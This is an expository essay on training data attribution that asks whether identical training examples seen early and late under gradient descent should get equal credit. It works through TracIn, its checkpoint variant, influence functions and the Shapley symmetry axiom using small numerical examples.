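# The symmetry axiom and training order: should identical training examples seen early and late receive equal credit?

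## Background: training by gradient descent, credit for data, and the symmetry axiom

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much each contributed to a model's behaviour, usually to its loss on a chosen test example. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled data and, in some proposals, to decide how much to pay the people who supplied it. Suppose the same sentence appears twice in a language model's training data, and the model trains on one copy at step 100 and the other at step 100,000. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that credits an example with the fall in test loss at the steps that use it, so it will usually give the two copies different scores. Yet a standard fairness condition, the symmetry axiom, requires equal credit for interchangeable contributors. Either the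 method is at fault, the two copies are not interchangeable, or the axiom is wrong for a sequential process.

### How gradient descent trains a model

A neural network's parameters $\theta$ are a long list of adjustable numbers. A loss function $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

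Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes that small step over and over. At step $t$ it picks a batch $B_t$, which is a handful of examples or sometimes just one, and updates the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at some step, and the sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ is the run's trajectory. An occurrence is one use of an example in one update. An example is usually used once per epoch, so in a three-epoch run it has three occurrences.

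The formula takes the gradient at $\theta_t$, the parameters at step $t$. The sentence at step 100 and its copy at step 100,000 therefore change the parameters in different directions and by different amounts. The model may already predict the sentence well by the later step, and then the copy changes the parameters only slightly.

If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training continues until it reaches the bottom, every order of the data gives the same final parameters. If training stops sooner, the order affects the result. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, and there are two training examples, with targets 1 and −1. If the loss is half the squared distance from the target and the learning rate is 0.5, each update moves the parameter halfway to the target. Training on 1 and then −1 moves the parameter from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25.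 The reverse order ends at +0.25. With many more passes and a suitably shrinking learning rate, both orders would settle at 0.

A second reason is that neural networks have a non-convex loss with many valleys. Early updates can determine which valley the model enters, and later updates then only move it around inside that valley. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that both reasons apply to large language models, because their loss is non-convex and their training often lasts a single epoch and stops well short of convergence.

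### Leave-one-out and the influence function

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function that takes one training example $z$ and one test example $z'$ and returns a number. A positive number means that $z$ lowered the loss on $z'$. The number also depends on the training algorithm, the other training data and the random seed, all of which the definition holds fixed.

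The most direct way to get such a number is to remove the example, train again from scratch and see what changes. Write $D$ for the training set and $A(D)$ for the parameters that the learning algorithm $A$ produces from it. The leave-one-out score is

$$\text{LOO}(z, z') = \ell(A(D \setminus \{z\}), z') - \ell(A(D), z')$$

*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls leave-one-out retraining the most "conceptually faithful" approach to valuing data. But it takes a lot of compute, since scoring $n$ examples requires $n+1$ training runs. It also works poorly when the data contains duplicates. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives a small dataset in which three points have non-zero leave-one-out scores. Duplicating every point reduces all the scores to zero, because removing one copy leaves the other in place. Garima and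 colleagues make the same point: deleting one of several copies is likely to change nothing, although the copies together matter.

To avoid the retraining, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older tool from statistics into deep learning. Instead of removing $z$ outright, the influence function asks how the trained parameters would shift if $z$ counted for slightly more or less in the average training loss. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise that average. At the minimum the average gradient is zero. Add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$, and the balance breaks by $\epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$. The parameters must move until the gradient is zero again, and how far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at $\hat\theta$)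 describes. To first order the shift is $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the test loss gives an estimate of the leave-one-out score:

$$\text{IF}(z, z') = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and parameters exactly at its minimum. Koh and Liang tested it where both assumptions hold, using a logistic regression trained on images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely. For networks whose training stops early or whose loss is non-convex, they fitted a convex approximation to the loss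 around the parameters where training stopped.

The influence function formula evaluates the test gradient, the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ at $\hat\theta$, the parameters of the final model. It doesn't include the step number or any earlier point on the trajectory. The early and late copies of the sentence have the same text and are scored with the same parameters, so they always get the same score, even when the order of training did affect the model. Equal scores are therefore no evidence that the two copies had equal effects. Wang and colleagues count this insensitivity to training order as a defect of influence functions.

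### The Shapley value and its four axioms

Leave-one-out measures an example's effect only when all the other examples are present, whereas the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, takes into account its effect when added to every possible subset of the others. It uses a utility function $U$ that measures how well training does with each subset $S$ of the data. Usually $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained from scratch on $S$, for instance its negative test loss, but *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) builds a utility from a single run instead.

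Now imagine the $n$ examples joining the training set one at a time. Each adds something to the utility when it joins, and how much it adds depends on who is there already. The Shapley value averages this marginal contribution over all $n!$ orders of joining:

$$\phi_z(U) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[\, U(P_\pi(z) \cup \{z\}) - U(P_\pi(z)) \,\right]$$

where $P_\pi(z)$ is the set of examples that come before $z$ in order $\pi$. These orders are a device for averaging. They are a separate thing from the order in which SGD processes the data, and it is easy to confuse the two.

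A small example shows how the Shapley value differs from leave-one-out. Suppose the data are two copies, $a$ and $a'$, of one example and a third example, $b$. Having at least one copy is worth 6, a second copy adds nothing, and $b$ adds 4, so the full set is worth 10. Leave-one-out gives 0 to each copy and 4 to $b$. Under the Shapley value, $a$ comes before $a'$ in half the orders and is credited with the 6, and $a'$ is credited with it in the other half, so each copy gets 3 on average and $b$ gets 4.

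Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed the Shapley value as an equitable way to value training data. The usual case for it rests on four axioms, and it is the only score that meets them all:

- Efficiency: $\sum_{z \in D} \phi_z(U) = U(D) - U(\emptyset)$. The scores add up to what the whole dataset achieved over no data at all.
- Symmetry: if $U(S \cup \{i\}) = U(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S \subseteq D \setminus \{i, j\}$, then $\phi_i(U) = \phi_j(U)$. Examples that make the same difference everywhere get the same score.
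- Linearity: $\phi_z(cU + dV) = c\,\phi_z(U) + d\,\phi_z(V)$ for any utility functions $U$ and $V$ and any numbers $c$ and $d$. A score for several test examples together is the sum of the scores for each.
- Null player: if $U(S \cup \{z\}) = U(S)$ for every $S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}$, then $\phi_z(U) = 0$. An example that never makes a difference gets nothing.

Ghorbani and Zou listed only the last three as conditions of equity and wrote that leave-one-out fails them. This appears to be a mistake, because Hammoudeh and Lowd class leave-one-out among the semivalues, their name for scores that satisfy exactly those three. Symmetry can also be checked directly. Removing $i$ leaves $j$ and the rest of the data, and removing $j$ leaves $i$ and the rest. If $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable, those two sets have equal utility, so $i$ and $j$ get the same score. Leave-one-out does fail efficiency,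 since its scores in the small case above add up to 4 when there were 10 to share. Switching from one score to the other therefore cannot settle a dispute about symmetry, since both satisfy it.

### Identical content and interchangeable effect

Two contributors are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes the utility of any subset that contains exactly one of them. The symmetry axiom requires equal credit only for interchangeable contributors. Whether two examples are interchangeable depends on how they affect utility, not on what they look like.

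Examples with different content can be interchangeable. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) studies an idealised dataset that falls into groups, where any one member of a group teaches the model everything the whole group would. The Shapley value splits the group's worth equally among its members, even if they are quite different data points.

Identical training examples are interchangeable if the learning algorithm is permutation-invariant, which is a common assumption. The output of such an algorithm depends only on which examples are in the training set and how many times each appears, not on their order. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, assume this throughout and call such algorithms "symmetric", a usage unrelated to the symmetry axiom. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, give two examples of permutation-invariant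 algorithms: an exhaustive search for the parameters with the lowest training loss, and gradient descent that starts from a fixed point and uses the whole dataset at every step.

For any algorithm of this kind, let $i$ and $j$ be identical examples and let $S$ be any subset that contains neither. The sets $S \cup \{i\}$ and $S \cup \{j\}$ have the same contents, counting repeats, and differ at most in the position of the added example. The algorithm ignores position, so it produces the same model from both, and the two sets have the same utility. Since this holds for every $S$, $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable and the axiom requires equal scores. Here "identical examples deserve equal credit" is a fair paraphrase of the axiom, and people often use it as one. For instance, *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) attributes very different prices for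 identical data to a violation of symmetry, and the violation to errors in estimating the Shapley value.

The proof's step about position fails for SGD with a fixed order. Suppose the data in the earlier one-parameter model are, in order, a copy of the example with target 1, the example with target −1, and a second copy of the first. Suppose also that $S$ contains only the middle example and that we train on each subset in the given order. Adding the early copy to $S$ gives the order 1, −1 and a final parameter of −0.25. Adding the late copy gives −1, 1 and a final parameter of +0.25. On a test example with target 1, the losses are about 0.78 and 0.28. The copies have the same content but different effects, so the axiom's condition is false and the axiom places no constraint on their scores.

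Most real training runs shuffle the data at random. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, observe that once the random draw is fixed, an algorithm need no longer be symmetric, because exchanging two data points may change the outcome. Before the draw, each copy is equally likely to land early. The two copies are therefore interchangeable and must receive the same score if $U(S)$ is the average performance over all shuffles, which is how Hammoudeh and Lowd say retraining-based scores should treat random training. They may well not be interchangeable if $U(S)$ describes only the shuffle that produced the model.

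## How TracIn scores identical examples seen early and late

TracInIdeal, the exact version of the method, and TracIn, its gradient approximation, usually score an early and a late copy of the same example differently, but TracInCP, the practical version that works from saved checkpoints, always scores them the same. All three follow from the same short piece of algebra, and a one-parameter model is enough to show how they differ.

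### The loss change at each step

Suppose training uses one example at a time, and let $z_t$ be the example it uses at step $t$. The update moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, and the loss on a test example $z'$ changes with them. No other example took part in that update, so Garima and colleagues assign the whole change to $z_t$. An example's TracInIdeal score is the total over all the steps that use it:

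$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[\, \ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z') \,\right]$$

Two copies count as two separate entries in the dataset, each with its own steps.

If we add up the scores of all $n$ examples, every step of the run appears in the sum exactly once. Each intermediate loss then appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. Only the two ends survive:

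$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z') = \ell(\theta_0, z') - \ell(\theta_T, z')$$

TracIn's scores add up to the total fall in test loss. Garima and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points from its gradients along a path between them. The total depends only on the end points, but each example's share depends on the path, which the order of the data helps determine.

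The earlier one-parameter model has a parameter $w$ that starts at 0. A training example with target $y$ has gradient $w - y$, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves $w$ halfway to $y$. The test loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which starts at 0.5.

In the two-step run, the model trains on A and then on B, two copies of an example with target 1. A moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5, and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. B moves $w$ from 0.5 to 0.75, and the test loss falls from 0.125 to 0.031. TracInIdeal therefore gives A 0.375 and B 0.094, which add up to the total fall of 0.469. A gets four times as much credit as B only because it came first, although leaving out either copy would harm the final model equally. If we swap the names A and B, the run stays the same but the scores switch. With a random shuffle, each copy is equally likely to be first, so each has an expected score of 0.234.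 Hammoudeh and Lowd note that identical examples always have the same expected TracIn score, though their actual scores in any one run almost certainly differ.

In the three-step run, the model trains on A, then on a different example C, which has target 0, and then on A's copy B. A moves $w$ to 0.5 as before and scores 0.375. C lowers $w$ to 0.25, which raises the test loss from 0.125 to 0.281, so C scores −0.156. B then moves $w$ to 0.625, which lowers the test loss to 0.070, so B scores 0.211. The three scores add up to 0.430, which is again the total fall in test loss.

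B has the same content in both runs and comes last in both, but its score more than doubles because C reversed part of A's effect on the model and B restored it. If C were more harmful, with a target of −1, it would lower $w$ to −0.25, and B would score 0.586, higher than A's unchanged 0.375. So TracInIdeal gives the higher score to whichever copy arrives when there is more test loss to remove. In most training runs that is the early copy, though the method has no built-in bias towards early examples.

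Training for several epochs hardly evens out the scores in the two-step run, because very little test loss is left to share by the second pass. If the model makes a second pass over the two copies with B first, B gains 0.023 and A gains 0.006, which brings the totals to 0.117 for B and 0.381 for A.

### From loss changes to gradients

TracInIdeal is awkward to use. Users must choose the test example before training starts, because the method measures the loss on that example at every step. The method also needs batches of one, but nearly all real training uses larger batches. There is no obvious way to divide a loss change among examples that changed the parameters together.

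A first-order approximation deals with the batches. If a step is small, the change in test loss is roughly the gradient of the test loss multiplied by the change in the parameters. Under SGD with one example per step, the parameters change by $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$, so

$$\ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z') \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$$

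Summing this over the steps that use $z$ gives TracIn:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the test example, and negative when that step raises the loss on the test example.

If the update averages the gradients of a batch of $b$ examples, the approximate loss change is an average of $b$ such dot products, and each example can simply take its own term:

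$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')$$

The TracIn score of $z$ is then the sum of its terms over all the steps whose batch contains it.

An equal split of the actual loss change, though simpler, wouldn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note. Suppose that $w$ is 0.5 and a batch contains one example with target 1 and one with target 0. Their gradients, −0.5 and 0.5, cancel, so neither $w$ nor the test loss changes. An equal split gives both examples zero, while TracIn gives the example with target 1 a score of 0.0625 and the other −0.0625.

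The approximation has a cost, which the two runs show clearly because their learning rate is so large.

| Run | Example | $w$ before and after | Test loss before and after | TracInIdeal | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | A | 0 → 0.5 | 0.500 → 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Two-step | B | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.125 → 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Three-step | A | 0 → 0.5 | 0.500 → 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
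| Three-step | C | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.125 → 0.281 | −0.156 | −0.125 |
| Three-step | B | 0.25 → 0.625 | 0.281 → 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.281 |

TracIn overstates the credit of A and B by a third and understates the harm that C did. Its scores for the two-step run add up to 0.625, but the test loss actually fell by 0.469. The error arises because TracIn uses the slope at the start of each step for the whole step, while the test loss flattens as $w$ approaches 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the overstatement would shrink to about half a percent.

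On real networks the approximation seems to hold up fairly well. Garima and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the estimated loss change at each step with the actual one for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978. That is reassuring only up to a point, since a method that overstated every change by a third would have a perfect correlation. Wang and colleagues measured the size of the error directly in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, using the language model GPT-2, and found that it was generally below 10%. (They call the first-order score "TracIN-Ideal", which invites confusion with the exact version.)

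The derivation also assumes plain SGD. Momentum, a common addition, carries part of each gradient into later updates, so an example keeps changing the parameters after the step that used it. Garima and colleagues say the formula should change to match the optimiser. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the changes would be substantial and would remove much of TracIn's simplicity.

### Why the late copy's score differs

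For each occurrence, TracIn multiplies the learning rate at that step by the dot product of the training gradient and the test gradient. The learning rate and both gradients can change between an early copy and a late one, so the two copies can get different scores. If both copies are in the same batch, these values are the same for each copy, and so are the scores.

The learning rate is the easiest factor to see because it doesn't depend on either example. Most training runs lower it over time. In Garima and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it fell in three stages to a thousandth of its peak. If the gradients were the same, an occurrence near the end of such a run would get a thousandth of the credit given to one near the beginning.

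The training gradient usually shrinks as well, because the model gets better at predicting the example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) shows that, for a language model, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next word. If $p$ is 0.5 when the model sees the early copy and 0.99 when it sees the late one, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the late copy's gradient is about fifty times smaller, other things being equal. Training on the early copy may itself have raised $p$.

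The size of the test gradient depends on what the model has learned about the test example from any source. If other training data have already brought the test loss close to zero, even an example that changes the parameters a lot can receive very little credit. In a model with many parameters, the score also depends on the directions of the training and test gradients, which may line up early in training and be almost at right angles later.

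In the two-step run the learning rate is constant, and the training and test gradients both halve between A and B, from −1 to −0.5, so A's score is four times B's. We can isolate the training gradient's effect with the fast form of HyDRA, a related method that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe. It uses almost the same formula as TracIn but takes the test gradient from the final model instead of from each step. At the final $w = 0.75$, that gradient is −0.25 for both copies, so A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.0625. The remaining factor of two comes entirely from the training gradient.

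In larger models these differences multiply, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the TracIn scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude. Two of the three factors can change without any change in how the model handles the training example, so the score may not reflect the example alone. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, object that TracInIdeal credits a fall in loss entirely to the example, although the model's state also contributed to it. They propose reading the score as the influence of the example *given* the parameters at that step. On that reading, the scores of A and B don't conflict, because they measure the same example at two different states, $w = 0$ and $w = 0.5$.

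### How checkpoints make the copies tie

To compute TracIn exactly, one must replay the whole run, with the parameters and the batch at every step. That is impractical for long runs, but most training runs save a checkpoint at regular intervals anyway. TracInCP uses only those. Suppose there are $k$ checkpoints, at steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$, that training uses each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next, and that the learning rate stays constant in between. Garima and colleagues then replace the unknown parameters at the moment of each use with the next saved checkpoint:

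$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z')$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the interval that ends at checkpoint $i$. TracIn sums over the steps that used $z$. TracInCP sums over the same $k$ checkpoints for every example, and the record of when the model saw $z$ has dropped out of the formula. Two copies with the same content have the same gradient at any given checkpoint, so every term is equal and the copies tie.

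If we save a single checkpoint at the end of the two-step run, where $w$ is 0.75, A and B each score $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.25$, or 0.031. If we save it at the end of the three-step run instead, where $w$ is 0.625, A and B each score 0.070 and C scores −0.117.

The TracIn paper suggests in a footnote that the checkpoint version, TracInCP, is in a sense better than the ideal one, because it ignores the order in which a particular run visited the data, and another run would have a different order. The paper also interprets TracInCP as an estimate of the effect an example would have had if training had visited it at each of the checkpoints. Under that interpretation, TracInCP can score an example that was never in the training data.

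K and Søgaard's experiments support the footnote's premise that scores depend heavily on training order. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images. They then repeated the training with only the data order changed and compared the scores from each pair of runs. For TracInIdeal, the average correlation was only 0.354, and the most influential tenth of the training images overlapped by 19%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. For TracInCP, the correlation was 0.849 and the overlap was 79%. They attribute the difference to TracInIdeal using the model's state after every step, while their TracInCP used it only once per epoch.

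Stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a method, though. In the same study, the methods whose scores changed least from run to run were the worst at identifying training examples that an attacker had planted. Whether ignoring the order is an improvement also depends on what the score is for. The order in one run is noise to someone who wants to know what an example tends to do under a given training procedure, but it matters to someone who wants to know how one particular model came to be as it is. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) uses TracIn for the latter purpose, and describes it as assigning contributions according to the actual work done during training. TracIn fits that description, but TracInCP fits it only loosely, because it gives a copy credit at checkpoints regardless of when the model used it.

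### Which checkpoints to use

TracInCP removes the dependence on when an example arrived, but its scores depend on which checkpoints the user chooses. In 2020, Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained an image classifier for 270 epochs. They ranked the images by self-influence, which is an image's score with itself as the test example and tends to be high when the label is wrong. The mix of classes among the top-ranked mislabelled images differed between the checkpoints from epochs 30, 150 and 270. Deer and frogs made up a larger share at epoch 30, and trucks stood out at epoch 150. The researchers thought this was probably because the model learns different classes at different times, and took that as a reason to sample several checkpoints. In the same experiments, weighting the checkpoints by learning rate gave much the same results as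 weighting them equally.

The smaller three-step run has the same problem. If we save the starting parameters, $w = 0$, instead of the final ones, A and B score 0.5 each, about seven times as much as before. C scores exactly zero, because the model fits it perfectly at $w = 0$ and its gradient is zero, so it looks harmless there even though it looks harmful at the final checkpoint. The scores add up to 1.0 with the starting checkpoint and 0.023 with the final one, while the test loss fell by 0.430.

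Wang and colleagues criticise TracInCP because its scores may deviate significantly from TracIn's and depend heavily on which checkpoints are selected. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a more recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also warns that using gradients only at selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

Garima and colleagues recommend sampling checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and more often where it falls faster. They would avoid the very beginning of training, where the loss fluctuates, and the period after convergence, where the gradients are tiny. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows much the same rule and keeps three checkpoints, each after a substantial drop in validation loss. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses far more computing power. For one text-classification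 dataset, it takes five evenly spaced checkpoints from each of 20 training runs, weights them by the learning rates over the intervals between them, and averages the scores over the runs. Averaging over runs makes the scores depend less on chance variation in any one run, but the evenly spaced checkpoints still determine which states of the model contribute to the scores.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) depart much further from the original idea by computing TracIn scores from the final checkpoint alone. The second paper does this to save computation. Garima and colleagues had warned that this could give noisy results. In their MNIST experiment, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full TracIn scores than scores from the last checkpoint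 did.

The factor $1 - p$ may be one reason. When TracIn gives a late copy little credit because the model already predicts it well, the low score is accurate, since the update at that step was small. But at the final checkpoint, the same factor can shrink the score of an example that taught the model a lot earlier in training. Yu and colleagues tested a way around this on language models they had trained on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They switched to a loss whose gradient lacks the factor, and scored each document only by its highest-scoring words and word fragments. The share of relevant documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several attribution methods. Neither change recovers when the model saw a document. Like the influence function, TracInCP cannot account for training order when it uses only the final checkpoint.

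## The case that identical examples deserve equal credit

In a shuffled run, a random number generator decides which of two identical examples comes first. Suppose two suppliers had each sold the developer one of the copies in the two-step run, and the developer paid them in proportion to the TracInIdeal scores. One supplier would earn four times as much as the other for the same record, solely because of the shuffle. On this view, a score that depends on the shuffle reflects luck, whereas people use attribution scores to learn about the example.

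People who score training examples usually want scores that will still hold on the next run. Someone who cleans a dataset deletes the harmful examples and trains a new model, which sees the remaining data in a new order. K and Søgaard therefore require that examples flagged as mislabelled be likely to harm other models as well as the one that produced the scores. The same problem arises in choosing data for fine-tuning, because a new shuffle may put an example anywhere in the run. *LESS* (2024), which presents a selection method based on TracIn-style scores, warns that such a score may favour an example solely because it would come earlier, when the learning rate is higher.

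Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. One of these images had a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), order also affected the finished model about as much as the random starting parameters did. Across five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed. Nobody would pay a supplier more because the starting parameters happened to suit its data, and a lucky position in the training order seems no better a reason to pay more.

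Better estimates would not remove the luck, because the exact effect of leaving out an example also varies with the data order. K and Søgaard retrained their small network under different data orders, leaving out each example in turn. The leave-one-out scores from different orders had an average correlation of 0.112 on one set of handwritten characters and 0.004 on a second.

*Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports that self-influence scores were considerably more stable than K and Søgaard's results would suggest, even when batch size, data order and initialisation all changed together. Results for groups of examples may be more stable too. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares language models trained several times with different seeds. The mix of subjects among the most and least useful examples changed over training in broadly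 the same way in every run except one in which learning had failed. So data does seem to have lasting properties that a score could capture, even if a single run is a poor way to measure them for a single example.

### The parallel with input features

Researchers who attribute a model's output to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image, have already faced a version of this problem, and they used symmetry to settle it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called integrated gradients. (Sundararajan later co-wrote the TracIn paper.) The method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and moves to the actual input along a path. Each input $x_i$ gets the part of the change in the output $F$ that comes from its own movement:

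$$\text{credit}_i = \int_{\text{path}} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, dx_i$$

As with TracIn, the shares add up to the total change whatever the path, but the path determines how they divide.

The function $F(x, y) = \min(x, y)$ rises from 0 to 1 as its inputs move from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. If $x$ moves first, the minimum stays at 0 until $y$ moves, so $y$ gets all the credit. If $y$ moves first, $x$ gets it all, even though the function is symmetric in the two inputs. The last input to move gets all the credit because neither can raise the minimum alone. In the two-step run, the first copy gets more credit because the copies partly replace each other.

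Integrated gradients avoids this by using a straight path, along which all the inputs move together. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the difference with the product $xy$. The straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives each input ½, while a path that curves to one side gives them unequal shares. (The minimum itself has no gradient where $x = y$, so the straight path gives no answer there, but a slightly smoothed minimum would also split evenly.)

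Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight path with a theorem that it is the only path method that always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Lerma and Lucas showed that this claim is too strong, because a method can use the straight path whenever two inputs start equal and end equal, use a curved path in all other cases, and still satisfy the definition of symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that its method, whose path adapts to the model, also preserves symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) showed that the straight path is the only one that qualifies if the scores must also stay the same under a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius. Their result covers paths along which no input reverses direction.

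The part of the theorem that holds without the extra condition is more useful for training. Lerma and Lucas proved that if two inputs start equal and end equal, a path that moves steadily from start to finish guarantees them equal credit only if it keeps them equal throughout. By analogy, two copies of a training example would be guaranteed equal credit only if they entered the run together, as they do when they share a batch. A run that uses one copy at step 100 and the other at step 100,000 is like a path that moves one input before the other.

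A defender of TracIn can reply that the training path actually happened, while the analyst invents the path from a black image to a real photograph. The network never processes the half-darkened versions in between when it classifies the photograph, and an invented path that favours one pixel over another would be arbitrary. An analyst who replaced the training path with a more symmetrical one would be describing a different run.

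This reply is right about what happened, but it doesn't show that payment or data cleaning should depend on it. The result of a lottery is also a fact, but we don't treat the prize as a measure of the winner's skill. The parallel therefore supports equal credit when a score is meant to describe the example, but offers little support when it is meant to describe the training run.

### Averaging over orders and seeds

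A training run can't easily move all its data in together, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that averaging over several paths can also preserve symmetry, even when no single path does. For example, the Shapley value for input features averages over all $n!$ orders of moving the inputs one at a time. For the minimum above, each input gets all the credit in half the orders, so it gets ½ on average.

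For training data, the equivalent is to average over the orders in which training could have used the examples. Suppose that training assigns the examples in any subset $S$ to its slots uniformly at random, and let $U(S)$ be the average utility over all the assignments and all the random starting parameters. Identical examples must then tie, and the proof is short:

1. Let $i$ and $j$ be identical, and let $S$ be any subset that contains neither.
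2. Take any assignment of $S \cup \{i\}$ to slots and put $j$ in the slot that $i$ held. This is an assignment of $S \cup \{j\}$, and it is just as likely.
3. The model sees the same content at every step in both cases, so from the same starting parameters it ends in the same place.
4. Every assignment of $S \cup \{i\}$ has exactly one such partner, so the averages are equal: $U(S \cup \{i\}) = U(S \cup \{j\})$.
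5. This holds for every $S$, so $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable and the symmetry axiom requires equal credit.

The table gives the average fall in test loss for each subset of the examples in the three-step run. A and B are the two copies with target 1, and C has target 0.

| Subset | Final $w$, by position of C | Average fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or C alone | 0 | 0 |
| One copy | 0.5 | 0.375 |
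| Both copies | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| One copy and C | C first: 0.5; C last: 0.25 | 0.297 |
| All three | C first: 0.75; C second: 0.625; C last: 0.375 | 0.401 |

The Shapley value averages what A adds over the orders of joining. A joins first in a third of them and adds 0.375. It joins straight after B in a sixth and adds 0.094, and straight after C in another sixth and adds 0.297. In the remaining third it joins last and adds 0.104. So

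$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.375) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.094) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.297) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.104) = 0.225$$

and B gets the same. C adds nothing when it joins first, −0.078 when it joins after one copy and −0.068 when it joins after both, so its score is −0.049. In the actual run, TracInIdeal gave A 0.375, B 0.211 and C −0.156.

One could also average the TracInIdeal scores over the six possible training orders. The copies tie again, at 0.254 each, and C gets −0.107. Both sets of scores add up to 0.401, but C looks about twice as harmful here as in the Shapley calculation. TracInIdeal measures the damage when C arrives, whereas the Shapley calculation uses test loss at the end of training, when later copies may have repaired some of the damage. Symmetry makes the copies tie but doesn't determine how much credit they get. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same ambiguity for the minimum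 of two inputs at $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while averaging over orders gives each input half, and they thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

As a practical version of the remedy, K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over models trained with different seeds. They tested this on training examples that an attacker had planted. Averaging helped every method they tried, and averaged TracIn scores were the best at finding the planted examples on both of their datasets. If the argument from luck is right, averaging should help with this kind of task, because a planted example is harmful wherever the shuffle puts it.

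### How often one example stands out from the noise

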